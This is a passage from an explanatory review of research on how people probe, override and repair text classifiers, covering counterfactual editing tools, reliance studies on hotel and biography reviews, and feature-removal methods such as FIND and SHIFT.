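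### Probing language models

Later studies let people explore language models in similar ways. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called LLM Analyzer. It divides a prompt into phrases that a user can remove or replace, runs many combinations, and displays the answers in a table. In one example, the model recommends a different antibiotic for a pregnant patient after a change to the prompt.

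The tool uses phrases because deleting single words can leave a broken sentence, and the bad grammar may then affect the model's answer. Users can also check whether two phrases matter only in combination, which they could miss by editing one phrase at a time. In a study in the 2025 version of the paper, all participants completed tasks such as explaining an answer and finding an edit that would change it, and they rated the tool favourably. The study shows that people can find influential phrases with the tool, but not whether they could predict the model's answers without it.

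Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested prediction directly, but supplied the edits themselves. They showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an edited version. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

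The explanations raised participants' accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but they raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. They could also mislead people. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

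People can also ask a system questions instead of editing the text. *InterroLang* (2023) let users ask about BERT-type models in conversation, for instance by requesting important words or similar examples. Participants then predicted the model's label correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation. But only six people took part, four of them had helped write the paper, and they could all see the explanations while guessing. The study also didn't compare their guesses with guesses made without explanations.

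The chat system *SimXAI* (2026) helped people answer more questions about a model correctly, and in fewer steps, than an earlier system did. A typical question was what the model would predict if a glucose level were 50. The result shows that a better chat system makes it easier to get information about a model, but not that people can predict the model's behaviour once the conversation is over.

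Some researchers now replace the human participants in simulation tests with language models, which can make explanations look more useful than they are. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these models could predict a classifier's labels with over 70% accuracy on several collections when given only the label names. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%. The language models seem to have classified the texts independently and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

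Hiding the label names did not solve the problem. The most successful "explanation" then revealed which name belonged to which label, without describing how the classifier worked.

### Whether editing can expose a spurious cue

None of these studies asked people which cues were spurious. In the hotel study, a successful edit changed the classifier's label without changing the experience described, but it did not necessarily reveal a spurious cue, because wording can be real evidence that a review is fake. Replacing "My husband and I" with "We" may remove a useful clue while leaving the description of the stay intact.

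Knowing why a word predicts a label would give people a better guess to test. Qu and colleagues also showed their eight participants short descriptions of the habits behind the highlighted words, such as naming prominent places in fake reviews. Participants then began to think about patterns instead of single words. In a larger study of 220 people, those who saw such descriptions were better at detecting fakes without a classifier's help than those who saw only the words. But seven of the eight people in the smaller study accepted descriptions that matched their own ideas and rejected others. That is an unreliable way to decide whether a pattern will hold elsewhere.

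A more useful edit would move the hotel to another city, for example by changing every "Chicago" in a fake review to "Houston". If the classifier has learned that fake reviews tend to name the hotel's city, its confidence should stay about the same. If its confidence falls sharply, it probably relies on the word "Chicago" and may miss fake reviews of Houston hotels. To draw that conclusion, someone must also know that people who invent stays in Houston tend to name the city, which they can learn only from reviews of hotels there.

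## Overriding the classifier while deciding

Someone who knows that a classifier relies on the word "Chicago" still has to decide whether to accept or override its predicted label for each new review. Overriding is a mistake whenever the label is correct.

### Two override rates

Two rates measure how well a person overrides a classifier: the share of its wrong predictions that they override, which should be high, and the share of its correct predictions that they override, which should be low. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) call accepting a wrong prediction "overtrust" and rejecting a correct one "undertrust".

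Let w be the override rate for wrong predictions, r the rate for correct ones, and a the classifier's accuracy. If there are only two labels, overriding a wrong prediction always gives the right answer, so the person's accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

The table applies this formula to three invented people who work with a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

| Person | Overrides when the classifier is wrong | Overrides when it is right | Agreement with the classifier | Accuracy |
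|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Ben | 60% | 15% | 76% | 80% |
| Cara | 24% | 24% | 76% | 66% |

Ann and Ben are equally accurate, so a study that reported only accuracy would miss that Ann accepts all the classifier's answers while Ben catches most of its mistakes. Ben and Cara agree with the classifier equally often, so a study that reported only agreement would miss that Cara's overrides have nothing to do with whether the classifier is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on people who decide with help from AI, excluded such studies for this reason. Only 22 studies met its criteria.

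The formula also shows why an accurate classifier is hard to improve on. Overriding raises accuracy only if (1 − a)w is greater than a·r. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, the share of wrong predictions a person overrides must be more than four times the share of correct ones. If it is right 87% of the time, the share must be nearly seven times as large.

### Knowing when a cue fails

In another invented example, 200 of 1,000 reviews contain a cue such as "chicago". A person ignores the classifier on those 200 and judges them without its help, getting 120 (60%) right.

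- If the classifier is right on 50% of the 200, it gets 100 right, so the person gains 20 correct answers.
- If the classifier is right on 80% of them, it gets 160 right, so the person loses 40.

The person, the cue and the classifier's reliance on the cue could be the same in both cases. So besides knowing that the cue exists, people need to know how often it fails in texts like the ones in front of them, and whether their own judgement is any better.

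Overriding the classifier often doesn't help with hotel reviews. In other cities, Qu and colleagues' Chicago classifier was right on 84% of the reviews it called deceptive, and their other figures imply about 69% for those it called genuine. The best of Ott and colleagues' three students was right on 62% of Chicago reviews. If people do no better on reviews from other cities, ignoring the classifier would make them less accurate on both groups. Ignoring it might still help on a narrower group, such as reviews of New York hotels that mention Chicago, but someone would first have to measure how often the classifier is right on them.

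### Hotel reviews without a tutorial

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, which preceded the tutorial experiments, Lai and Tan (2019) gave people different amounts of help with the same hotel reviews. Groups of 80 crowd workers saw three practice reviews and then judged 20 others. The help came from a linear classifier that was 87% accurate.

| Help | Accuracy |
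|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The highlights were unsigned, with darker shades for more important words. Without the predicted label, they improved accuracy only slightly.

The steady gains in these results mostly reflect how willing people were to follow the classifier. Because the classifier is right 87% of the time, anything that makes people who guess at random follow it will raise their accuracy. Someone who always followed it would have beaten every group in the table.

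People who saw the label and highlights followed 78.7% of the predictions and were right 72.5% of the time. The published figures imply that they overrode about 26% of the wrong predictions and 21% of the correct ones. Per 1,000 reviews, they would correct about 34 of the classifier's mistakes and replace about 179 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

Lai and Tan measured how often people followed correct and incorrect predictions in five conditions. People followed the correct ones more often in all five, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. In one of those two, the software highlighted words at random, so real highlights can hardly explain how people told correct predictions from incorrect ones. People also followed the classifier more often when they saw random highlights than when they saw only its label, but less often than when they saw real highlights (73.4%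 of the time, compared with 78.7%).

The experiment shows that people are poor at choosing which predictions to override when they know little about the task. Like the tutorial experiments, it used only reviews of the same Chicago hotels, so it is weaker evidence of what people would do where the word "Chicago" regularly misleads the classifier.

### Highlights raise agreement with right and wrong predictions

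People have a better chance of catching mistakes in a task they can do themselves. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether reviews of beers and books were favourable. The researchers chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the classifier was right on 84% of them, about as often as people working alone. A third task used multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test. In total, 1,626 people took part.

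The researchers compared explanations with just showing people the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it. For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the label and confidence they reached 89%, which was better than either people or the classifier alone. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, adding explanations also did not make people significantly more accurate than showing the label and confidence alone.

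For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the prediction was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. Highlighted words are evidence for the predicted label, but most reviews contain some words that support each label. A reader who sees only the praise highlighted in a mixed review may overlook a complaint at the end.

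Book reviews were a partial exception. When the classifier was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the classifier's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so an obvious mistake may have made them warier of the classifier. People judging hotel reviews at work would rarely get such feedback.

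### Texts unlike the training data

Both experiments tested people on texts much like the classifier's training data. Liu and colleagues argued that this gives people little chance to contribute, because the classifier's patterns work well on such texts. They expected people to be better at spotting its mistakes on unfamiliar data, where some of the patterns would fail.

They used one text dataset and two tabular datasets. The texts were online biographies from the collection that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, and the task was to choose among five professions: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. The tabular datasets described criminal defendants. People used one to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and the other to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.

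To create a shifted test set, the researchers trained the biography classifier only on texts of at least 281 characters and tested it on shorter ones too. They trained the defendant classifier on people aged about 25 and over and also tested it on younger people. Each participant judged ten familiar cases and ten shifted ones. Each of the three collections had six groups of 216 people, and the groups received different kinds of help during training and while deciding.

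The table shows how people without any help compared with the models.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, shifted cases | Model, shifted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession (text) | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |
| Breaking release terms (table) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (table) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

The gap between people and the model was smaller on the shifted cases, and this was also true for nearly all the groups that received help, but no group significantly outperformed the model. For biographies, every group did significantly worse than the model, even on the short texts.

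The gap narrowed for different reasons in different tasks. When predicting whether defendants would break their release terms, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions on the shifted cases, as Liu and colleagues had hoped. With biographies, people who received help accepted wrong predictions about as often on short texts as on long ones, but they agreed with more of the correct predictions. The researchers suggest that a longer biography makes people more confident in their own opinion, so they reject more correct predictions.

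For text, the shift did not make people better at catching mistakes. But using short biographies is a mild shift. The classifier has fewer words to use, but "surgery" presumably remains good evidence for a surgeon. A better test would use biographies in which a spurious word suggests the wrong occupation, such as those of female surgeons if the classifier associates "she" with teaching. Liu and colleagues considered splitting the biographies by gender, but the classifier's accuracy changed by only 3 points, too little for their purpose.

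Their training phase also taught people that the classifier relied on such words, without any hint that this might be a bad reason for a prediction. In a quiz after each practice biography, participants had to pick out a word that counted towards the predicted profession. In one example, the right answer was that "she" counted towards "teacher".

### Whether interaction helps

Some groups in the same experiment could explore the model's predictions. For biographies, they could delete any word and see how the prediction changed, choose how many words to highlight, and look up the weight of each word. For defendants, they could change details such as age, race or the number of earlier arrests.

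Interaction did not make people more accurate than fixed highlights did, on either familiar or shifted cases, and it did not reduce the share of wrong predictions they accepted. Participants with the interactive versions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. In the two tasks about defendants, they were more likely to say that the help they had while deciding was useful.

Part of the reason may be that people did not know what to look for. In a pilot study with 15 students, some used the interactive features only when prompted. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

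Interaction may also have strengthened people's existing biases. In the tasks about defendants, Liu and colleagues asked participants which three details had most influenced their own predictions. For predictions about breaking release terms, people with interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often than people without them, and earlier convictions less often. For predictions about reoffending, they named race and sex more often. The researchers consider this evidence preliminary, and race was among the three details most closely correlated with reoffending in that data. They did not ask this question in the task about biographies, so the result does not show that deleting words from a text has the same effect. It is still a reason for caution, because people who can test any feature may test the ones they already believe matter.

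### How intuitions lead people to override

As described earlier, Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that people need their own ideas about a task to see where a classifier is wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues observed how people use such ideas. They asked 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to think aloud. Half judged professions from biographies, and half judged incomes from tables.

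Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases in a different order, with the predicted label and one of two kinds of explanation. For biographies, the explanation was either LIME highlights or the two most similar training biographies with their true and predicted labels. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong on 6 of the 16.

They identified three routes to an override:

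- A strong opinion about the answer. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn a lot, and rejected a prediction of low income.
- An opinion about a feature. One noticed that the classifier had picked up "university" but overlooked "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not mainly a professor.
- A belief about the model's weaknesses. Some participants discounted predictions when the explanation gave a high weight to gender.

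The last of these is close to what someone would do about a spurious pattern. But a classifier can predict the correct label partly for a bad reason. If a biography mentions lesson plans and a classroom as well as "she", the label "teacher" is probably right, however much weight the classifier gives "she". Someone who rejects every prediction that rests partly on gender will override some correct ones.

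The table shows how often the final answer was correct for biographies, depending on whether the classifier and the person's first answer were right.

| Classifier | First answer | Correct in the end, with highlights | Correct in the end, with similar biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 41.2% | 75.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.1% | 21.1% |
| Right | Right | 95.7% | 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 72.2% | 58.3% |

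When people saw highlights and the classifier disagreed with their initially correct answer, they gave up that answer in 10 of 17 cases, a sample too small for a precise percentage. In four of those ten cases, the person disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway, so people don't always override a classifier when they notice that its reason is poor.

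Participants' overall accuracy on biographies was 60.0% without help, 64.4% with highlights and 71.2% with similar biographies. The classifier was right on 62.5% of the cases. Highlights significantly raised participants' accuracy when the classifier was right and significantly lowered it when the classifier was wrong, as they had for beer reviews. Similar biographies did not lower accuracy when the classifier was wrong. Chen and colleagues consider these comparisons exploratory because the study was small.

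One explanation is that similar biographies let people read the text first and form their own opinion, whereas highlights on the text led some to skim the coloured words. The similar biographies could also show that the classifier was unreliable. If it had mislabelled both, participants usually became eager to reject its prediction for the new biography.

That signal may disappear when a spurious pattern causes the error. For an honest review of a New York hotel that mentions Chicago, the most similar training reviews would all be about Chicago hotels, where the word usually predicts the right label. The software would then show two correct predictions, which would make its wrong prediction for the New York review look more trustworthy.

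### Persuasive explanations and evidence

Explanations written by language models might help more, since they can give reasons in full sentences. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, using tables instead of texts. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

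None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate. People followed predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and in a further analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of this increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. People followed predictions less often with extremely persuasive explanations than with neutral ones, perhaps because they found them unconvincing. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

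Giving people evidence they can check for themselves seems more promising. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to check claims with the help of a language model that labelled each claim true or false. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two documents the model had used, then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict and a percentage showing how certain the model was.

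Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. This difference was much larger than for hotel reviews and did not depend significantly on the type of explanation. Participants reported relying on the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more often than on anything else. Those without a written explanation were the most likely to open every document.

The documents probably helped, but everyone could open them, so the experiment does not show how people would have done without them. Caution was also especially useful because half of the verdicts were wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 87% of the time, then in every 1,000 verdicts they would send about 84 mistakes and 231 correct verdicts for more research. Questioning that many correct verdicts may be acceptable if it leads to more research, but it would do more harm if each decision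 put a wrong label on a text.

The result also applies only where such evidence exists. A fact-checker can compare a verdict with a document, and a reader can compare a sentiment label with the review itself. Someone judging whether a hotel guest is lying has no such evidence unless the website can provide a booking record.

### Helping people choose when to override

Researchers have tried several ways of making people more selective about when they rely on AI, with mixed results. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that their intervention helped people rely on AI more appropriately, five reported a negative effect, and six reported no clear effect.

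One approach is to make people decide before they see the prediction. Bansal and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen on loan defaults, in which showing the prediction after people gave their own answer helped, although they still did not outperform the model. Chen and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues found that design features that force people to think harder can help them rely on predictions more appropriately, but people like using these features less. Deciding first protects a good judgement from the classifier's influence, but offers little protection when the first answer is a guess, as it was for most people who read the hotel reviews.

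Another approach is to show evidence for both labels when the classifier is uncertain. Bansal and colleagues tested this with beer and book reviews. When the classifier's confidence was below the median of about 89%, the software also highlighted words that supported the other label. People then agreed less often with the uncertain predictions, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. When they doubted a prediction, they still had to find the right answer.

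In that experiment, seven of the classifier's eight mistakes for each kind of review were among the 25 least confident predictions, so low confidence was a useful warning. Low confidence would still not reveal confident mistakes like those in the newsgroup messages.

A more direct remedy would be to flag texts that contain a known cue. For example, a note might tell the reader that the classifier relies on the word "Chicago" and that the hotel is in New York. None of these experiments tested such a flag, but Lai and Tan found that the wording of a warning can matter a great deal. They falsely told some participants that the classifier was about 50% accurate, which would have made its predictions worthless. Those participants followed it more often than people who were given no figure. When the researchers added that this meant it was correct "5 out of 10 times", people followed it about 10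 percentage points less often, which was roughly the same rate as with no figure.

A flag should therefore probably give the classifier's record on similar texts as a count, for example that it was right on 5 of 10 reviews of New York hotels that mention Chicago. The count has to come from labelled reviews of New York hotels, not from the Chicago collection. If the classifier is right less often than people working alone, the software could also hide the predicted label on those texts. People working alone were right on 51.1% of hotel reviews, so hiding the label there would make sense only if the classifier was doing no better than guessing.

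## Using people's judgements to repair the classifier

Overriding a classifier corrects only one text, and the same word may cause another error in the next. People can instead mark what the classifier should not rely on, so that a program can change the classifier itself. Marking "posting" as irrelevant, for example, can improve every later prediction. A bad judgement, such as removing a useful word like "floor" from the hotel review classifier, can likewise harm every later prediction.

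Researchers have asked people to judge single words, explanations of single predictions, and the features that a neural network has learned.

### Editing the list of words

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) proposed explanatory debugging, in which the program shows the user why it made a prediction and the user corrects the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program that sorts messages into two folders. It displays every word the classifier uses as a pair of bars, one for each folder. Users can add or remove words, drag a bar up or down, and undo any change.

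The classifier estimates how likely a word w is in folder c from

P(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is an extra count, normally 1, that stops the probability from being zero. The sums run over all the words in use. Dragging a bar changes p, as if the classifier had seen the word more or less often.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which together occur 90 times in each folder, and p, the number added to each word's count, starts at 1. "Puck" occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, so its probability is (3 + 1)/(90 + 10) = 4/100 for hockey and 1/100 for baseball. Each "puck" in a new message therefore multiplies the odds of hockey over baseball by 4. If the user raises p for "puck" in the hockey folder from 1 to 6, its probability for hockey becomes 9/105, and the factor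 rises to about 8.6.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with five labelled messages about hockey and five about baseball from the 20 Newsgroups collection, and participants had 30 minutes to improve it. One group could edit the words and label more messages, while the other could only label messages.

| | Could edit words | Could only label messages |
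|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score with the short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score for understanding the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could edit words removed an average of 7.4 of the program's ten starting words and added 34.5 of their own. Their classifiers did better than those of people who only labelled messages, as long as both used a short list of words. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers did better, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages.

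When a classifier has seen too few texts and labels are easy to collect, extra labels can help more than edited words. A spurious pattern is a different problem. Another 1,000 messages from the same newsgroups would contain the same frequent posters, so labelling them would only strengthen the link between a poster's name and a topic, whereas editing can remove the name.

The group that could edit words also understood the classifier better, mainly because they recognised less obvious words that affected its predictions. However, they had some help, because only their questionnaire included a list of important words like the one in the prototype.

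### Deleting words in three rounds

Ribeiro and colleagues tested word removal on a classifier with a known fault, the one that used "posting" to recognise messages about atheism. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw ten messages, each with up to ten influential words, and marked the words the classifier should not use. A program then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier.

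Ten people took part in the first round, which produced ten new classifiers. Five more people worked on each of these, producing 50, and a third round produced 250. Each final classifier was therefore the work of three people in succession. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the whole repair took just under 11 minutes.

The workers' deletions raised average accuracy on the web pages about religion, and the gain was larger when SP-LIME chose the messages than when they were chosen at random. Workers removed about 200 words with SP-LIME, compared with 157 with random messages. They largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

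The workers did not know that anyone would test the classifier on web pages. They judged each word only by whether it had anything to do with religion. This was enough because, in the newsgroups, the words unrelated to the topic are mostly the same ones that fail to predict the label elsewhere. It would not be enough for the hotel reviews, where useful words like "floor" also seem unrelated to the label.

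### Turning corrections into new training texts

Deleting a word works only for classifiers that use a list of words, but people can correct BERT and similar models by changing the models' training data. CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting introduced in 2019, does this one explanation at a time. As Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) describe it in *FIND*, the program picks an unlabelled text, predicts its label and shows the user a LIME explanation. The user removes the irrelevant words from the explanation, and the program uses this correction to generate altered training texts and retrain the classifier.

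How well this works depends on the alterations. In an invented collection of 1,000 messages, half are about atheism, and "posting" occurs in 198 of those but in only 2 of the messages about Christianity. The odds ratio between the word and the Atheism label is

(198 × 498) / (2 × 302) ≈ 163

If the program adds 300 copies of Atheism messages with "posting" removed, the odds ratio falls to 82, but 99% of the messages containing the word are still Atheism messages. If it instead adds 300 copies of messages on each topic and puts "posting" into a random half of them, the odds ratio falls to 3.3. Users can't prompt this second change by correcting only Atheism messages, and explanations of Christianity messages will rarely show them the word.

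Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, use random values in this way for data that change over time. To save the user effort, their program asks for help only when an explanation is concentrated on a few features, which may indicate a spurious pattern. In tests on data about shapes and electricity prices with planted cues, it asked at most 106 times in 40,000 steps. They warn that a user's correction can become outdated if the spurious pattern changes. Corrections to a text classifier could become outdated in the same way when a company starts using it in a new city.

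Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues argue that correcting single explanations can make a classifier worse overall, even when each correction is sensible, and that users can correct only the problems that appear in the examples they are shown.

### Whether the order of examples affects corrections

People who correct explanations see them one after another, and the early ones could influence how they judge the rest. Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw a system's correct answers first came to rely on it too much, while those who saw its errors first underestimated it. Their participants could not correct the system, but an earlier experiment that let people make corrections found no effect of order, although making corrections lowered their trust.

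Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs. Everyone saw a correct box on 60% of the photographs, but for some people the share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, and for others it fell from 80% to 40%. On average, people's final boxes covered about three quarters of the face in either order. The order had its clearest effect on difficult photographs with a misplaced box, where people who had seen many errors early kept 19% of the misplaced box's area, compared with 24% for the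 others.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the classifier had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second. Participants' ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness did not depend on the order in either experiment.

The order of explanations therefore seems to be a minor problem for this kind of feedback. But participants were looking for a face, so they knew what a correct answer looked like. Someone deciding whether "my husband" is a fair reason to call a review fake has a less clear standard, and may be more easily influenced by the previous ten explanations.

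### Switching off what a network has learned

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues designed FIND so that people could judge a whole classifier at once. They used convolutional neural networks, which slide a window of two, three or four words along a text. Each network had 30 learned features. A feature responds to certain phrases, and its value for a text is its strongest response anywhere in that text. A final layer combines the 30 values into a label.

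To show people what a feature responds to, FIND displays a word cloud of the training phrases that activate it, with stronger responses in larger type. One feature might show "love love", "love my" and "loves his". If people judge a feature irrelevant, the program switches it off in the final layer:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f lists the 30 feature values, W holds the weight of each feature for each label, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Q is a table of the same shape as W, initially filled with ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Switching off feature i means filling column i of Q with zeros. The program then retrains the final layer on the original training data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

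In an invented example, a classifier has three features. The first responds to posters' names, the second to words like "atheists" and the third to words like "Jesus". Their weights are 1, 1.5 and −1 for Atheism, and −1, −1.5 and 1 for Christianity. A Christian web page by someone called Keith has feature values of 2, 0 and 1.5. The totals are 0.5 for Atheism and −0.5 for Christianity, so the probability of Atheism is 0.73. Switching off the first feature changes the totals to −1.5 and 1.5, which lowers the probability of Atheism to 0.05.

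### What crowd workers switched off

The researchers first checked whether people could judge the word clouds. They trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. Ten crowd workers rated each word cloud, and the researchers divided the 30 features into three groups of ten by average rating. Switching off the ten best-rated features made the restaurant classifier much worse, while switching off the ten worst-rated slightly improved it. For product reviews, even the worst-rated features were slightly useful.

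In the next experiments, workers answered a simpler question. They chose the label that a word cloud was relevant to, or answered that it could be either. The program switched off a feature unless most of them chose the label that the network used it for. With 30 features and ten workers for each, repairing one network took 300 answers.

For the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, workers' answers switched off an average of 14.3 of the 30 features. Many of the phrases for Atheism contained names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. The table gives the average F1 scores of three networks.

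| Test texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |

On the web pages, the F1 score for the Atheism label alone rose by about 15 points.

A classifier trained on reviews of clothes had less obvious faults. Six of its features were switched off based on workers' answers. One of these features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in favourable reviews because parents write that their child loves something. Switching off the six features raised the average F1 score on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products, but by less than in the newsgroup experiment. Most of this classifier's features were already relevant.

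### Features that mix a good cue with a bad one

The researchers also tried to reduce gender bias. One set of networks classified biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and tended to mislabel female surgeons and male nurses. The instructions told workers not to treat gender words as a sign of either occupation. Their answers switched off 11.3 features on average. A measure of how unequally the networks mislabelled male and female surgeons fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and for nurses it fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

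Some of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Workers had reasonably called these features relevant, since the classifier should look for surgery and nursing. But each phrase also contains a pronoun, and a feature can only be kept or removed as a whole, so removing the pronoun also removes the reference to surgery or nursing.

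One person then went through the word clouds again and switched off every feature whose main phrases included a gender word. This reduced the bias further and lowered the overall F1 score only slightly, from 0.950 to 0.933.

The results were worse for abuse detection. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on a collection in which texts about women were usually labelled abusive. They switched off 12 of the 30 features based on workers' answers, but gender bias increased on both this collection and comments from Wikipedia. Again, many of the remaining features mixed the two cues, here mentions of women and abusive language, for example by responding to "these girls are terrible".

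Retraining may explain why the bias rose instead of staying the same. After the program switches off some features, it refits the final layer to the same biased data. If the features that mix abuse with gender remain, the layer can give them more weight to make up for the ones switched off. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The stricter rule, which removes anything involving gender, switched off 18 features on average. It lowered the bias on both collections, except on one measure for the Wikipedia comments, which barely changed. It also lowered the F1 score by 4% on the original collection and 1% on Wikipedia. The crowd had judged each word cloud sensibly, but the question gave them no way to say that a feature was both relevant and biased.

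FIND is also hard to use on larger models. The standard version of BERT has 768 features before its final layer, so asking ten workers about each one would take 7,680 answers. The method also worked less well on a network that reads words in sequence, perhaps because the word clouds did not accurately show what its features responded to.

### Finer features from a sparse autoencoder

One remedy for mixed features is to split them into purer ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the internal numbers of a language model as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time:

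x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here x is the original list of numbers, vᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is the part of x the features don't capture. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many features as x has numbers. Each feature can then be much narrower than the original units, and respond only to language about women, for example.

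Their repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. A program finds the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, using integrated gradients.
2. A person looks at texts that activate each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. The program can then retrain the classifier on the same data to recover some lost accuracy.

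The researchers tested SHIFT on an extreme case. The training biographies described only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly, and the labels were equally consistent with a classifier that learned either one. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

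| Classifier | Occupation correct | Occupation correct in the worst group | Answer matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The last column shows the classifier's accuracy if its answer is read as a guess about gender, so 50% is ideal. The repaired classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used a labelled biography of a female professor or a male nurse. Retraining on the one-sided data did not bring the bias back, presumably because little information about gender was left to learn from.

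Human judgement also compared well with labels as a way to choose features. When a program used the balanced biographies to choose the 55 features that mattered most for guessing gender, overall accuracy was the same, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%. The procedure depended on the finer features. When Marks and colleagues tried it on the model's neurons instead, they found almost none they could interpret. Even removing 55 neurons chosen with the help of the balanced labels raised accuracy in the worst group to only 41.5%.

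The researchers judged the features themselves, having built the gender pattern into the data. They present SHIFT as a way to remove signals that nobody has identified in advance, but they already knew which signal they were looking for. An outsider might keep some of the 55 features they removed, or remove some of the 12 they kept. The crowd workers in the study only rated how easy the features were to interpret, and found them easier than neurons.

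### What later work did with SHIFT

Most later work replaced the human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the method on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and used a language model to judge which features were interpretable. Scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, so mostly the same autoencoders scored well either way.

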